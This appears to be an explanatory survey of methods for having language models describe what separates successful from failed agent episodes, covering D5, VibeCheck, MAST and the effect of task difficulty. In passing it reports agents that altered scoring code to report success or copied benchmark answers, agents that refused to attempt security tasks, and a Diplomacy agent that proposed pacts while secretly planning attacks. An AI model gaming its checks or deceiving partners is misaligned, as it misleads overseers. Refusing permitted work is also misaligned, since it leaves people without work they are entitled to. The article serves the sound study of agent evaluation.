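# Using language models to describe what separates successful from failed agent episodes

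## Agent episodes, transcripts and the question of what separates success from failure

An AI agent is a language model, or another trained policy, that acts over many steps in an environment, usually through tools. It issues a command and uses the result to choose the next one. The scaffold consists of the prompts, tools and control code around the model. An episode, also called a run, rollout or trajectory, is one complete attempt by an agent at a task. The transcript, also called a trace or log, is the written record of an episode, including messages, visible reasoning, tool calls and the environment's outputs. After the episode, a grader, or in training a reward function, gives it an outcome label of success or failure.

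A single benchmark can produce hundreds of thousands of transcripts, far more than anyone will read. Researchers have therefore begun giving them to a second language model, which compares successful and failed episodes and proposes, in plain words, what the successes share that the failures lack. A person or a model then checks each proposal, episode by episode.

In an invented example, an agent must add up the value of all orders from the North region in a firm's database and write the total to a file. The same agent attempts the task twice.

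| Step | Episode A (success) | Episode B (failure) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prints the current folder, which the task does not require | Lists the tables in the database |
| 2 | Lists the tables and their columns | Looks up the columns of the orders table |
| 3 | Looks up which values occur in the region column and finds N, S, E and W | Adds up orders whose region is "North" and gets 0 |
| 4 | Adds up orders whose region is "N" and gets 48,210 | Writes 0 to the file |
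| 5 | Writes 48,210 to the file, then reads the file back | Reports that the task is complete |

In A, unlike in B, the agent looked up the region codes, printed the folder and read its own output back. A programmer will suspect that looking up the region codes made the difference, but one pair of episodes is not enough to establish whether it did. Two hundred episodes might be enough, if the suspicion is stated in terms of something that can be counted.

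A hypothesis is a plain-language statement that is true or false of a single episode and that supposedly holds more often in one group than in the other. "The agent looked up which region codes exist before it filtered by region" qualifies, because anyone with the two transcripts can mark A yes and B no. "Successful agents are more careful" does not qualify, because a reader would have to decide what "careful" means before marking even one transcript.

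A success rate does not show why an agent succeeded or failed. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent that fixes a software bug may have understood the bug or may have copied the patch from the project's version history, and that a low score can come from a weak model or a poor scaffold. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) ran agents repeatedly on ITBench, a benchmark in which agents diagnose faults in computer systems. Their best model, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 89% of the scenarios in at least one run but only 51% in every run. The same agent therefore both succeeded and failed on many scenarios, and the difficulty of the task cannot explain the difference between those runs.

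### What people find when they read

*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) gives an idea of what reading transcripts by hand can achieve. The study covers 900 transcripts from three models (Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1), each of which attempted ten tasks 30 times. The tasks involved files, spreadsheets and databases, with names and data randomised for each episode. The readers began without categories and noted patterns as they recurred.

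Some of the differences found between successful and failed episodes are very clear. One task asked for seven particular lines from a long text file. Granite fetched the lines one at a time in its 24 successes, but in its six failures it fetched one large block and tried to pick out the lines itself. "The agent fetched each line separately" is therefore true of every Granite success and no Granite failure. Yet DeepSeek fetched a block in four of its 30 episodes on the same task and succeeded each time, because it had switched on an option that prints line numbers. The better hypothesis is that in failing episodes the model had to count lines unaided. Granite's transcripts alone would give a reader no reason to prefer this hypothesis.

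In a second case, DeepSeek succeeded in 20 of 30 episodes on a task with four spreadsheets. In all ten failures, it had previewed only the first few lines of each file before writing its code, and so misjudged the values it had to filter by. But Roig does not report how many of the 20 successes also stopped at a preview, so it is unclear whether this habit separates the failures from the successes. On a related task, with one relevant spreadsheet among four, DeepSeek also began by sampling the files, and it succeeded in all 30 episodes.

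The study's counts for single tasks deserve more trust than its summary statements. Its broadest conclusion, that recovery from errors predicts success better than getting things right at first, rests on the readers' judgement rather than a count. Language models also drafted about 30% of the paper, including its abstract and conclusion.

The larger obstacle is volume. The 900 transcripts are one eighth of what these three models produced on these ten tasks, and less than half a percent of the more than 200,000 that the benchmark had generated. Each transcript is tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments) long, or hundreds of thousands for models that reason at length. Roig's team had wanted language models to do the reading and tried several, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models reported plausible patterns and cited specific episodes as evidence, but some of the findings did not hold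 up when checked, and the team went back to reading by hand.

### Faulty steps and fixed lists

Two other kinds of transcript analysis resemble the search for what separates successful from failed episodes. One looks for the step at which a single failed episode went wrong, such as step 3 in episode B. Finding that step requires no successful episode, but the result can mislead anyone who wants to know what separates the groups. On one of Roig's database tasks, Granite began with wrong guesses about table and column names in the 13 successful episodes as well as the failed ones. It then looked up the real structure of the database only in the successful episodes. Someone who read only a failed episode might well blame the initial guess.

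The other kind sorts failures into a fixed list of types. The best-known list is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) drew it from 150 transcripts averaging over 15,000 lines each. Its fourteen types fall into three categories: flaws in system design (the agent repeats steps, or does not recognise when to stop), misalignment between agents (an agent withholds information, or acts against its own stated reasoning) and faulty verification of the result.

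*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to 310 ITBench transcripts from three models. The table gives each model's mean recall (the share of true root causes that the agent named) and the number of distinct failure types per failed episode. The last two columns, from Jha and colleagues, show how often incorrect verification, one of the failure types, occurs in each group.

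| Model | Mean recall | Failure types per failed episode | Incorrect verification, failed episodes | Incorrect verification, successful episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 75.5% | 2.6 | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.6% | 4.7 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.4% | 5.3 | 94% | 50% |

A fixed list makes such comparisons possible because every model is checked for the same fourteen failure types. The counts of 2.6, 4.7 and 5.3 show that the weaker models went wrong in more ways at once, but not which of the five or so types in a failed GPT-OSS episode caused the failure. Many of these failure types also appear in successful episodes. Step repetition occurs in over 90% of Kimi-K2's successes. For Gemini it is more common in successes (71%) than in failures (59%), perhaps because diagnosing a fault involves querying the same metric repeatedly.

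Incorrect verification separates successful from failed episodes by 52 percentage points for Gemini. But an agent that checks a wrong answer and then submits it has verified incorrectly almost by definition, so part of that gap simply reflects the outcome. Sebin and colleagues classify this type of failure as fatal in one place and recoverable in another.

A more important problem is that a fixed list can miss a kind of failure entirely. Jha and colleagues also checked whether the agent in each ITBench investigation came across the component that had failed. In a substantial share of cases it never did, although a chain of dependencies led there from the visible symptom. None of the fourteen types describes this failure, though premature termination comes closest. Yet it matters a good deal. When the researchers reordered the investigations so that paths from symptom to cause came first,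 without adding information, the rate at which agents solved a scenario in most of their runs improved by 14 to 70%, depending on the model.

A list of failures also leaves out good habits. On one database task, DeepSeek succeeded in all 30 episodes, so someone who only sorts failures would have had nothing to read. In 27 of those episodes, DeepSeek first looked up which region codes existed, much as in episode A.

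A list of failure types also depends on which systems its makers studied. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares MAST with a new list for agents that serve different principals and keep private records. Some of the new types have no counterpart in MAST, and three MAST types, including step repetition, do not arise when each agent holds its own context. Cemri and colleagues do not claim that MAST covers every failure.

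### Why the answer is worth having

The simplest use of these descriptions is to fix an agent's mistakes. When Roig's team told Granite to examine the database's structure first, it went from 13 successes in 30 runs to 30 in 30 on the task where it had guessed names. DeepSeek had trouble on a harder database task, often because it replaced a company missing from the data with one of a similar name. A hint raised its success rate over eight runs from 52.9% to 87.5%. However, besides correcting that habit, the hint stated the rule that a missing company means an answer of 0.

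Sometimes the task needs repair instead. Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, where an agent serves simulated airline customers under a written policy. They looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, or that stronger agents failed relatively more often. They had language models judge the failed transcripts, then checked each task by hand. Of the 50 tasks, 25 had flaws: nine had answer keys that conflicted with the policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight contained database or grading errors. When these 25 tasks were excluded, the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

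The two figures imply a pass rate of about 1.6% on the discarded half, so those tasks were close to impossible to pass reliably. Whether a task is flawed is still partly a matter of judgement. A separate team at Amazon flagged 24 tasks, and the two lists share 20. The instructions for the judging models also excluded every episode that had passed, so the search could find flaws that lower scores but not tasks that agents pass without doing the work.

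The third use is in training. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour came before a reward, whether or not that behaviour caused it. In the three DeepSeek episodes where the model did not look up the region codes, it assumed that the code matched the wording of the task, which happened to be true. These episodes have the same outcome label as the other 27. If a training environment always used matching codes, an agent could learn to rely on the match and then fail when a real database used "N". Comparing successes with failures could reveal such a cue only if the match held in some episodes and not in others.

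An agent can succeed without solving the task as intended, so successful transcripts need reading as much as failed ones. The cases that Kirgis and colleagues collect include web agents that found the benchmark's answers in a public repository and agents that altered the scoring code to report success. Failures can also mislead. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, led to a 16% underestimate of one model's performance, and some agents fail security tasks because they refuse to attempt them. Kirgis and colleagues advise first counting how common a behaviour is under each outcome, because cheating that occurs almost only in failed episodes, for example, hardly inflates a score. They also warn against making causal claims from such counts without an experiment.

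People run evaluations to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and Kirgis and colleagues argue that what matters is whether a success would survive a small change of scaffold or environment. An agent that copied a patch from the version history could not do so again if that history were removed. Finding an unforeseen shortcut is arguably a capability of its own, and the result is good enough for someone who only wants this one bug fixed.

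They concede that better benchmarks would remove some of these problems, though no designer foresees every shortcut. They find it harder to answer the objection that language models reading transcripts are unreliable in the same way as agents. They reply that looking for one specific behaviour is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, and the airline audit partly supports this. Measured against the manual verdicts, GPT-5 caught 23 of the 25 flawed tasks but also flagged twelve sound ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 24 and flagged nine sound ones. Both models had the answer key and a five-step procedure to follow. Roig's team had asked the more open question of what patterns appeared across many transcripts, with no behaviour named in advance, and the plausible answers it got proved unreliable.

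## How a language model proposes and checks a difference between two sets of texts

A model asked to find patterns across hundreds of transcripts must both think of a pattern and establish that it holds. Earlier research on short texts assigned these tasks to separate models. One model, the proposer, reads a few texts from each group and writes candidate hypotheses. Another, the validator, takes one hypothesis at a time and judges whether it holds for each text.

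In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) framed the task as a search for a short description that is true more often of texts in one collection than of texts in another. For example, if one collection holds sentences that activate a certain artificial neuron and the other holds sentences that do not, the description might be "is military-related".

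### Guessing from a few texts, counting on many

To score a description, the 2022 system repeatedly draws one text at random from each collection, and a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters chooses which of the two fits the description better. The model chooses the text from the target collection nearly every time if the description is good, and about half the time if it is useless. Human judgement defines the right answer, but it is expensive, so the system uses the model instead.

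The proposer was GPT-3, whose prompt had room for only five texts from each collection. Five random texts may not show the difference if the collections overlap, so the researchers trained a small classifier to tell the collections apart and favoured the texts it was most confident about. GPT-3 then completed the sentence "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1 ...". The software stopped it at the first comma or full stop so that each hypothesis contained a single claim. Thirty different sets of texts, with two completions each, gave 60 hypotheses. The validator ranked them on 400 random pairs, checking each pair in both orders, and the system returned the top five.

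GPT-3 had not been trained for this task and no suitable data existed, so the researchers collected 302 hypotheses, from "loves school" to "is written in first person", and had GPT-3 write texts to fit each one. Crowdworkers removed the texts that did not fit. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to recover each hypothesis from five texts that fitted it and five that did not.

The researchers tested the system on 54 existing classification tasks for which people had already described the positive class in words. For each version of the system, they rated how close the best of its five descriptions came to a human one, without knowing which version had produced which description.

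| Version of the system | Same meaning | Close | Correlated only | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (13 billion parameters), no training, no validator | 4 | 0 | 6 | 44 |
| The same, with validator | 11 | 6 | 10 | 27 |
| The same, with training and validator | 22 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), with training and validator | 31 | 10 | 7 | 6 |

The first two columns add up to the share of tasks on which the system matched a human description or came close: 7% for the weakest version, 61% for the trained smaller model and 76% for the largest. With neither training nor a validator, even the best of five proposals was unrelated to the human description in 44 of the 54 tasks. The validator alone raised the number of good matches from 4 to 17. The researchers did not systematically test whether the validator still helped once the proposer was trained, but they noticed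 it removing unrelated proposals.

The 76% figure is also generous because it credits the best of five descriptions. The largest version scores 59% if only the top-ranked description counts. Some of its misses were odd, such as "contains a word that rhymes with 'tree'" as its best description of a set of questions that ask about an entity.

In other cases the human description was wrong. Many researchers had used a dataset called SUBJ to test whether models can tell subjective from objective sentences. The system described one class as quotes from film reviews and the other as plot summaries. Both descriptions received the lowest rating because neither resembled the human label. But Zhong and colleagues reread the paper that introduced SUBJ and found that the sentences did come from reviews and plot summaries. Agreement with a human description is therefore an imperfect test of a method meant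 to find what people have overlooked.

In a second case, on a dataset of spam text messages, the system proposed that spam "has a higher number of hyperlinks". The researchers gave ten of their own work messages, all containing links, to a classifier trained on that dataset. It marked all ten as spam, but none after the researchers removed the links. This test established that links drove the classifier's decisions, which the description alone could not have done. The validator contributed little here, since a simple rule would have been better at spotting hyperlinks.

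### A stated goal and a score for validity

Two large collections of texts differ in many ways, most of which don't matter to the person asking. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduces a task, called D5, in which the user states a goal. In the paper's main example, doctors have patients' reports on drug A and drug B and want to compare side effects. "Mentions feelings of paranoia" would be a useful answer. A difference in spelling might be just as real, but it wouldn't help the doctors compare side effects.

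D5 also dropped the pairs. Each hypothesis now applies to one text at a time, as a hypothesis about an agent applies to one episode. Its validity is

V(h) = E_A[T(h, x)] − E_B[T(h, x)]

Here h is the hypothesis and x is a single text. T(h, x) is the certainty, from 0 to 1, that h is true of x. E_A and E_B are the averages over texts from collections A and B. V is 1 if h is certainly true of every text in A and certainly false of every text in B, 0 if h is equally common in both, and negative if h is more common in B.

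To measure T, the researchers asked three crowdworkers how sure they were, on a scale from "certainly yes" (1) through "neutral" (0.5) to "certainly no" (0), and averaged the answers. Many later systems have a model answer only yes or no, so V is the share of yes answers in A minus the share in B. Suppose A holds 100 successful episodes and B holds 100 failed ones, and the agent looked up the region codes in 80 of the successes and 30 of the failures. The validity score of "the agent looked up the region codes" is then 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

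The threshold for V is a separate decision. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2025 toolkit for comparing datasets, has a model mark each document 0 or 1 and accepts any difference above 1%, which is a very low threshold.

A hypothesis with a high validity V may still not be worth knowing. If A holds high-scoring essays and B low-scoring ones, "achieves higher scores" has a V of 1 by definition and explains nothing. The finding that failed agents verify their answers incorrectly is partly uninformative for the same reason. Zhong and colleagues therefore rate relevance separately, from 0 to 2.

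The D5 system first splits each collection at random into an exploration half and a validation half, and has access only to the exploration half. It then builds a prompt from up to 25 texts per collection, the user's goal and an instruction to list hypotheses. A classifier again picks out texts that show the contrast well. The system also balances the selection so that no single word is much more frequent on one side, because the proposer would otherwise tend to report that word. It repeats the process with new texts until it has 60 hypotheses.

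Some proposed differences need rewording before anyone can check them against individual texts. "Is more likely to include slang" compares one collection with another, so it can't be judged true or false of a single text. GPT-3 rewrites it as "includes slang". Other cases are harder to repair. In a comparison of two airlines, the proposer wrote "mentions American Airlines' staff being unfriendly and unhelpful". Read literally, that can only be true of reviews of American Airlines, so it would separate the collections even if the staff of both airlines were equally rude.

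The validator is Flan-T5, a smaller open model that the researchers trained on 3,138 human judgements. It judges whether each hypothesis is true of each text, and these judgements give V′, an estimate of V. A t-test then gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the hypothesis were true equally often in both collections. The system discards every hypothesis with a p-value above 0.001. It then repeats the procedure with A and B swapped to find hypotheses that are truer of B.

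This filter runs on the exploration half, which also supplied the proposer's texts. The validation half is reserved for evaluating the system afterwards, so a hypothesis that passes the filter has not yet been tested on held-out texts. This matters little for D5, because its collections average about 17,000 texts and the proposer reads a few hundred at most. It would matter more with 100 successful and 100 failed episodes, because the proposer might already have read most of the episodes the validator checks.

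*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) closes this gap with a later method for comparing two models. The judge sees one held-out text at a time, without being told which model wrote it, and scores from 0 to 100 how well the hypothesis attributes the text to one of the two models. The method then applies a statistical correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

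### Planted differences and open problems

To test whether D5 recovers a real difference, the researchers built 300 artificial problems, each with ten texts per collection. Every problem contains a planted difference that matches the goal and a distractor that does not. For example, the goal might be to compare topics. Between 60 and 100% of the texts in A are about sport and the same share of those in B are about art, so the correct answer is "is sports-related". However, all of A is in English and all of B is in French. Language separates the collections perfectly, so a system that ignores the goal will probably report the language difference instead.

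The table gives the share of problems on which the system's answer meant the same as the planted difference, as judged by another language model, Claude v1.3. The system returned its highest-scoring hypothesis when it used the validator and a random hypothesis when it didn't. The last row comes from a variant built from New York Times articles, with topic and location as the two differences.

| Proposer | Goal and validator | Validator only | Goal only | Neither |
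|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 12% | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 15% | 8% | 5% |
| GPT-4, newspaper articles | 55% | 28% | 22% | 16% |

Stating the goal raised the GPT-4 version's accuracy from 15% to 27%. Most of that gain came from more relevant answers. Without a goal, the model can give a true answer, such as "is in English", that counts as wrong on the test. Adding the validator had a larger effect, raising GPT-4's accuracy from 8% to 27% when the goal was stated.

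Under strict marking, the best version still missed the planted difference in almost three quarters of the problems. Its score rises to 53% if answers that are only similar in meaning also count. These proposers date from 2022 and 2023, so the absolute figures are a poor guide to how well current models would do. The benefit from the goal and from the validator is more likely to hold for newer models, since it appeared with every proposer the researchers tried.

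For real collections, which have no known answer, the team assembled 675 open problems with 4.4 million texts in all, from airline reviews and rap lyrics to the errors of language models. The researchers rated hypotheses for a sample of 100 problems without knowing whether the proposer had been given the goal. They rated 79% as fully relevant when it had and 52% when it had not. Crowdworkers' ratings improved much less, from 1.44 to 1.56 on the scale of 0 to 2.

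Several of the open problems already compared success with failure. One used dialogues in which a buyer and a seller negotiate the price of second-hand goods on Craigslist. A dialogue counted as a success if it contained an acceptance, and as a failure if one side rejected the deal or quit. Like an agent episode, such a dialogue runs over several turns towards an outcome. The description "one side accepts the offer" would separate the two groups almost perfectly, but it would teach a negotiator nothing because it only restates the definition of success. The researchers did not publish a checked finding on the negotiations, so it is unclear how well the system worked on them.

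The system produced 3,296 findings on the open problems. Because human checking was expensive, the researchers had crowdworkers check only 21 of them, for about $1,500, using texts from the validation half. Thirteen passed, at a threshold that should keep false findings below 10%. The researchers had picked findings that were relevant and likely to pass, so 13 out of 21 is not the system's overall success rate. Six of the thirteen appear below.

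| Finding | Collection in which it is more common | V (people) | V′ (model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mentions lack of legroom" | Reviews of Air Canada's low-price subsidiary, against Air Canada | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| "mentions children or family" | Happy moments described by women, against men | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| "discusses coronavirus-related topics" | Headlines from 2020, against 2019 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| "refers to illegal immigrants as criminals" | Trump's speeches on immigrants, against Obama's | 0.09 | 0.19 |
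| "references violence or aggression" | Lyrics from the 1980s, against the 1970s | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| "uses vivid imagery and metaphors to convey a feeling" | One cluster of poems, against other poems | 0.09 | 0.45 |

The model scored all thirteen findings higher than the human judges did, averaging 0.29 against their 0.12. The two sets of scores also come from different halves of the data, so the difference in judges may not explain the whole gap. The model's scores matched the human scores better in ranking than in size, with a rank correlation of 0.71.

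A further experiment suggests that optimising a proposer against such a validator is unwise. The researchers trained Flan-T5, on groups of four texts, to propose the hypotheses that Flan-T5 itself scored highest. Flan-T5's score for its proposals rose from 0.22 to 0.37, while the human score rose only from 0.07 to 0.10.

The human scores are small. A V of 0.08 for "mentions children or family" means that the women's texts fit the description only slightly more often than the men's, and a reader could not tell from most individual texts whether a woman or a man wrote them. With large collections, even a small difference can have a tiny p-value.

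The main limitation Zhong and colleagues acknowledge is that the system finds correlations, not causes. Women may mention family more often simply because they mention people of all kinds more often. The crowdworkers could also have added their own bias if they tended to read women's activities as family-related. The researchers suggest that a language model could propose such rival explanations for testing, but they did not build this.

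The findings also overlap. A comparison of airline reviews produced one hypothesis about rude, unprofessional staff and another about rude, unhelpful staff. The scoring doesn't reward variety, so a list of ten findings can contain only three or four distinct ones.

Other hypotheses seem clear until someone applies them to a text. For example, it is unclear whether "I woke up this morning" fits the hypothesis "mentions people", because the only person it mentions is the speaker. Crowdworkers also cannot reliably judge hypotheses that need expertise, such as whether a contract contains an irrevocable licence.

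In a small early trial, members of the team wrote two to four valid hypotheses for each pair of text groups. GPT-3 wrote four to six, though about a third of those were variations on another. GPT-3 found something new for nearly every pair, but for about a third of the pairs, the people found something GPT-3 had missed. Using both seems sensible when there are few enough texts for people to read.

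### From collections of texts to the behaviour of models

In the studies described so far, the texts in A and B differed in subject as well as author. A comparison of two language models can avoid this, because both can answer the same questions. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that compares models this way. Each item is a prompt with one answer from each model, so a difference between the answers cannot come from one model having had harder questions. Repeated runs of an agent on the same task offer a similar advantage.

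VibeCheck describes differences as traits with a low and a high end, such as a tone that runs from formal to friendly. GPT-4o proposes the traits by reading the prompts and answers in batches of five and listing how the models being compared seem to differ. Two cheaper models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70b, then act as judges. For each trait, each judge scores every pair of answers 1 or −1, depending on which answer ranks higher, or 0 for a tie. Language models tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so each judge compares every pair in both orders. If the result changes with the order, the pair counts as a tie.

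The average of these scores over all prompts is the trait's separability, which serves the same purpose as V in D5. VibeCheck drops a trait if its separability is below 0.05. It also drops a trait if Cohen's kappa between the two judges is below 0.2, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This second check is meant to filter out vague traits, though 0.2 is a lenient threshold. D5 had no such check for its hypotheses.

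A simple classifier then uses only the trait scores to predict which model wrote which answer. GPT-4o is given the pairs the classifier got wrong, along with the existing list of traits, and asked for differences not yet on the list. This loop partly addresses D5's repetitiveness, since each round concentrates on what the earlier traits fail to explain. After three to five rounds, new traits stopped helping much.

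Dunlap and colleagues tried VibeCheck on conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between the answers of two models. Llama-3-70b was about as popular as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus there, although it did worse on standard benchmarks. VibeCheck found that Llama was friendlier and funnier, used more formatting and made fewer remarks about ethics. The classifier identified the right model 80% of the time using such traits, and 72% of the time using a fixed list of ten common traits.

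But the traits predicted which answer people preferred only about 61% of the time, no better than the fixed list and not far above the 50% expected by chance. A trait can therefore separate two groups very well and still have little to do with the outcome of interest. The researchers add that even a trait that predicts preference may not cause it, since an answer can seem more engaging simply because it is accurate and clear.

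For mathematics problems, VibeCheck kept only the questions that both GPT-4o and Llama-3-405b had answered correctly. It found that Llama put its steps under headings and explained too much, and the classifier then identified the model 97% of the time. This restriction is useful for comparing how two models work, but it can't be used to compare successes with failures, since those groups differ in correctness. Dunlap and colleagues warn that when two models differ a lot in accuracy, the proposed traits may be mostly about accuracy. Comparisons of successful and failed episodes are likely to run into this problem every time.

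They also compared VibeCheck's output with the differences that 200 human annotators had earlier described between GPT-3.5's answers and human ones. VibeCheck found most of the same differences. It missed that GPT-3.5 may fabricate facts and sticks to the literal question where people infer a hidden meaning. The researchers think VibeCheck probably missed these because its proposer was a GPT model, and both are weaknesses of GPT models. They did not test this by repeating the comparison with a proposer from another model family.

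The judges make mistakes too. When asked which of two answers was more accurate, GPT-4o-mini chose Llama's claim that a parabola opens downwards over GPT's correct answer that it opens to the left. Running VibeCheck again on the same data can also produce different traits, so a trait found in only one run is somewhat suspect.

Later tools keep the general approach but change the order of the steps. StringSight, a framework on Lisa Dunlap's website for analysing model traces, first has a language model list the behavioural traits in the responses, then groups similar traits and measures how much each group matters. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) likewise uses a clustering method inspired by Dunlap and colleagues' work, and compares it with one based on sparse autoencoders. When a model lists traits before the two sets of texts are compared, no prompt has to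 hold many texts from both sets, which helps when the texts are as long as agent transcripts.

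## What changes when the texts are agent episodes

D5's prompts held up to 25 texts from each of two collections. An agent episode can run to 50,000 tokens, so the same prompt filled with episodes could need 2.5 million tokens. Length is the most obvious difference between an agent episode and an airline review, but three others are more dangerous because each can produce a difference between successes and failures that has nothing to do with how the agent worked. Episodes come from tasks of unequal difficulty, their endings often reveal the outcome label, and a study usually has hundreds of them, whereas D5 had thousands of texts.

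### Fitting an episode into a prompt

One way to shorten episodes is to summarise them. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used two rounds of summaries to study how a language model's behaviour changed as it learned to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and compete for territory. Gemini 2.5 Flash first cut each episode from about 50,000 tokens to about 10,000, then condensed the 36 summaries from each training batch into one of about 10,000 tokens. Each batch summary therefore covers about 1.8 million tokens of play, a reduction of about 180 to 1. Claude Opus 4.5 then proposed hypotheses from 50 of these batch summaries.

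The summaries preserved long-range strategy. One hypothesis was that the agent proposed pacts while secretly planning to attack the same powers, which no single message would reveal. The summaries lost most of the exact wording, and probably much of what the summarising prompt didn't ask for. The prompt asked for diplomatic exchanges, strategic decisions and anomalies. A batch summary also doesn't show in how many of the 36 episodes something happened, so nobody can compute a validity score from it.

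Yan and colleagues also tried a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features. These features often match nameable concepts, and only a few are active at once. The team split the full transcripts into overlapping pieces of 1,024 tokens, fed them to a separate model, and recorded which of 262,000 features became active. They kept only the activity on the agent's own text and reduced each feature to one number per episode, such as its average or maximum.

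These features captured small verbal habits that a summary tends to leave out, such as the agent breaking off with "Wait" to correct its reasoning or switching to a foreign language mid-conversation. But a single number per episode does not preserve the sequence of actions, so an agent that checks its orders before submitting them looks the same as one that checks them afterwards. Leaving out the environment's text also hides what the agent was responding to.

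A third approach keeps the order of events and discards almost everything else. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 transcripts from 19 coding agents that each attempted the same 500 software bugs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. It used fixed rules to turn each step into one of 13 symbols for the action and its result. For example, P is a clean edit, Ps is an edit that causes a syntax error, Vp is a test run that passes, and Vf is one that fails. An episode of 40 steps becomes a string of 40 symbols, and hundreds of these strings fit into a single prompt.

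The symbols do not show whether an edit made sense. One bug in the plotting library Matplotlib doubled a figure's resolution every time a program saved and reloaded it. The correct fix was three lines in the code that saves the figure. The best agent found the right file but edited four other files that control the display. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined twelve bugs like this, which needed only small fixes but defeated all 19 agents. In ten of them, the agent misjudged where in the program the fix belonged. Its edits ran and passed the tests it had written, so its string of symbols could easily belong to a successful episode.

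*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute and other bodies, recommends splitting long transcripts into pieces or giving the model only certain types of message, because language models tend to overlook the middle of a long text. But some behaviour makes sense only in the context of the whole episode. When Dubois and colleagues looked for agents that refused to attempt security tasks, they gave the model complete transcripts, since an agent may refuse at first and comply later. They also advise asking the model to cite the relevant lines, because models sometimes report content that is clearly not in the transcript. They acknowledge that much of this advice comes from informal experience.

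Shortening episodes harms the validator more than the proposer. A proposer that reads summaries may miss a good hypothesis, but a validator that reads them will mark a behaviour absent whenever the summariser left it out. It therefore seems best to propose hypotheses from shortened episodes and check them against the full ones. With 200 episodes of 50,000 tokens each, a validator that checks 60 hypotheses one at a time reads 600 million tokens. Checking all 60 in a single pass reduces this to 10 million, but Dubois and colleagues list the effect of looking for several behaviours at once as an open question.

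### Hard tasks and the habits that go with them

Suppose an agent attempts one easy task and one hard task 100 times each. It succeeds in 80 of the easy episodes and 20 of the hard ones. It runs tests in 20 of the easy episodes and 80 of the hard ones, and running tests does not affect whether it succeeds.

| | Successes | Successes with tests | Failures | Failures with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
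| Easy task | 80 | 16 (20%) | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| Hard task | 20 | 16 (80%) | 80 | 64 (80%) |
| Both tasks | 100 | 32 (32%) | 100 | 68 (68%) |

Over both tasks, the validity score of "the agent ran tests" is 0.32 − 0.68 = −0.36, but within each task it is zero. The failures contain more testing only because most of them come from the hard task, where the agent runs tests more often. A proposer would probably notice the overall difference, a faultless validator would confirm it, and it would pass any ordinary test of significance. Someone who acted on it might then tell the agent to stop running tests.

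In research on coding agents, task difficulty has confounded comparisons of episode length. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports that failed episodes were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and the benchmark. Mehtiyev and Assunção also found that failed episodes were longer for all 19 agents they studied, but all 19 took more steps on harder tasks. When they compared different agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, successful episodes were longer, averaging 44.0 steps compared with 39.6 for failed ones.

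This doesn't mean that longer episodes are better, because the second comparison holds the task fixed but not the agent. Stronger agents may both take more steps and succeed more often. Each agent attempted each task only once, so no comparison in these data can hold both the task and the agent fixed.

Repeated runs can show how much task difficulty alone contributes. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that predict whether an agent will fail. It uses a standard measure, AUROC, which is the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

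In their small example, an agent solves one task from the Django web framework in nine of ten runs and another in one of ten. A predictor that uses only each task's failure rate, and no transcripts, gives every run of the first task a risk of 0.1 and every run of the second a risk of 0.9. Its AUROC is 0.90 over all 20 runs but exactly 0.5 within either task, because every run of a task receives the same score. Across 80,036 transcripts from three models, predicting from each model's failure rate on each task similarly gave an AUROC of 0.945 overall and 0.500 within a task. In two of their single-model collections, over 99.93% of success-failure pairs compared runs of different tasks, so the overall AUROC contained almost no information about why one run of a task went better than another.

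The remedy is to compare within a task. Let V_t be the validity score for task t alone. The overall score is then a weighted average over tasks:

V_within = Σ w_t V_t / Σ w_t

A task's difficulty is the same on both sides of the subtraction, so it cannot create a difference. In the example with the tests, both values of V_t are zero, so their average is also zero. If the data come from several agents, each combination of agent and task needs its own V_t.

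The analyst chooses the weights w_t. For their within-task AUROC, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues weight each combination by its number of success-failure pairs. A combination with five successes and five failures gets a weight of 25, and one with nine successes and one failure gets a weight of 9. Equal weights would give more influence to rare outcomes, and to the noise from having only one failure to compare against.

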